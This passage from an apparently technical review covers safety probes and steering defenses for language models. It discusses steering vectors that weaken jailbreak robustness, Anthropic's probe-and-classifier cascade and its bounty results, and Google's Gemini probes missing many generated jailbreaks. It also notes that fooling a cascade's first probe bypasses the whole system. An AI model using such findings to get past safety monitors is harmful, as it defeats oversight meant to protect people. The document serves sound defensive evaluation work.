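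On Llama 3.1 8B, steering with a difference of means lowered the safety score from 0.97 to 0.93 on plain harmful requests, but from 0.55 to 0.27 on jailbreaks. Across all four models and five methods, the score on jailbreaks fell by 0.05 to 0.30. The prompts were fixed, so an attacker who adapted to the steered model could lower the score further.

Goyal and Daumé suggest that the vectors push a prompt toward compliance if the model represents it as harmless, as it often does with jailbreaks. Xiong and colleagues report that mixing harmful prompts into the data for the compliance vector reduced the damage. The two results are compatible because Xiong and colleagues compared the safer vector with the original compliance vector, while Goyal and Daumé compared steering with no steering. Adding safety examples may therefore help without restoring the model's original robustness.

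Some of the damage may not depend on the vector's meaning. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found that steering in a random direction could raise compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%. Meaning evidently matters too, because *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering raised jailbreak success by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, depending on the behavior. The paper attributes these effects to overlap between the steering vectors and the part of activation space involved in refusal.

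An attacker benefits from a steering vector's harmful side effect without finding or understanding the vector, so keeping the vector secret does not protect against it. A service that combines a defensive vector with one for style or format also needs to test them together, because a result for the defensive vector alone may not hold for the combination.

### Hidden probes in deployed systems

Anthropic and Google have published results for probes in systems where outside attackers can't read the weights or the probe's score. These probes detect harmful exchanges and don't steer the model, but the results are still the best available evidence on how well activation-based defenses hold up against attackers who can only send queries.

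*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations throughout each exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, also reads the text, and the system uses a weighted combination of the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

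Anthropic offered bounties of up to $35,000 to people who could break the system. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. It took 30 hours to find. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions in that much detail.

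The paper compares this rate with those of earlier systems:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The probe-based system has the lowest rate, but one discovery is too few to establish that it is the most robust. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. That calculation treats attempts as independent, which they aren't when one person keeps refining an idea. Anthropic also changed the bounty rules and half of the target questions between campaigns.

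When bounty participants fail to break a system, stronger attackers may still succeed, as an earlier result shows. Participants found no attack that made the two-classifier system answer every question in nearly full detail, but experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The newer system might hold up better against such experts, but the bounty results don't establish that.

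Google's published results are less favorable. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe they selected for further tests reads one middle layer. It computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, so a short harmful passage can stand out in a long prompt. Their work informed the probes Google deployed, which may differ from this one.

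The table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test set | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding prompts | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Plain short attacks | Miss | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Miss | 26.25% | 13.51% |
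| Existing jailbreaks | Miss | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Newly generated jailbreaks | Miss | 42.46% | 20.65% |

A tester who used only existing jailbreaks would have concluded that the probe missed about 1 in 40, but it missed more than 2 in 5 newly generated ones. Kramár and colleagues call the second set adaptive. They used automated search to improve the instructions for writing the prompts, but a model wrote each prompt in a single pass, without feedback on whether that prompt had evaded the probe. An attacker who could keep revising individual prompts might do better still, and the paper acknowledges that its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

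These miss rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's discovery rate because Kramár and colleagues count individual prompts that a monitor misses, while Anthropic counts only attacks that answer most of a set of difficult questions. Legitimate security work also closely resembles preparation for a cyberattack, which makes detection harder.

Neither study separately measures how much secrecy helps. That would require attacking the same probe twice with equal effort, once with access to its weights and once without. The results show that secrecy is not enough to make a detector reliable, since a large share of Google's generated prompts got past a probe whose score an outside attacker couldn't see.

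Query limits probably help more against automated search than against a skilled person. The original GCG attack uses 256,000 queries to find one suffix, more than all of Anthropic's participants made against the final system. An attacker without a copy of the model would have trouble running such a search unnoticed. The one high-risk vulnerability in the bounty program took far fewer attempts.

The benefit of extra layers depends on how they are connected. If one detector misses 20% of attacks and another misses 10%, only 2% get past both, provided that both read every input and their errors are independent. In Anthropic's tests, the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other, so combining a probe with a classifier adds useful information.

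In a cascade, however, the second classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so an attacker who fools the probe fools the whole system. An attacker who keeps a steering gate closed likewise leaves the model unsteered. The operator of a cascade can reduce this risk by setting the probe's threshold low, so that it flags more exchanges, including many harmless ones. Anthropic's probe flagged about 110 times as many exchanges as the complete system did. A steering gate could use the same approach if a more accurate second check decided whether to apply the vector.

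### What a claim needs to state

"The defense reduces attack success to 4%" could describe a strong defense, a weak attack or a strict judge. A reader can tell these apart only if the report of the test includes:

- **The attacker.** What they knew and could control, and whether the search ran through the defense exactly as deployed.
- **The undefended result.** How often the same attack, with the same budget, succeeds without the defense.
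- **The budget.** The number of optimization steps, queries, restarts and tries per request. The length limit on replies matters too, because a checker may count a harmful answer as a failure if the limit cuts it off.
- **The sample.** Counts and an interval as well as a percentage, and whether the requests or attack families also appeared in the data used to fit the defense.
- **The judge.** What counted as success, and how often people agreed with the judge on replies from the defended model.
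- **The cost.** Benign utility at the same dose and threshold, including on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
- **The tester.** Who ran the attack, and which other attacks they tried.

A paper can report much of this in a few sentences, for example: "On gpt-oss-20b, an attacker with CounterSteer's exact vector and dose ran 500 steps of GCG through the defended model. A rule-based checker counted 2 successful tool hijacks in 52 cases, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 13.0%. The same suffixes succeeded in 22 cases without the defense. A separate search over 24 wordings succeeded in 3 of 18 cases." This sounds less impressive than "4% attack success", but a reader can tell what the test covered.

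Designers should also fix the defense's settings before the final test. Russinovich found that an alternative configuration won every comparison during development, but the result reversed on the held-out cases. If the claim concerns a deployed service, the test has to cover the whole service. Anthropic found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could let harmful requests through even when the classifiers worked.
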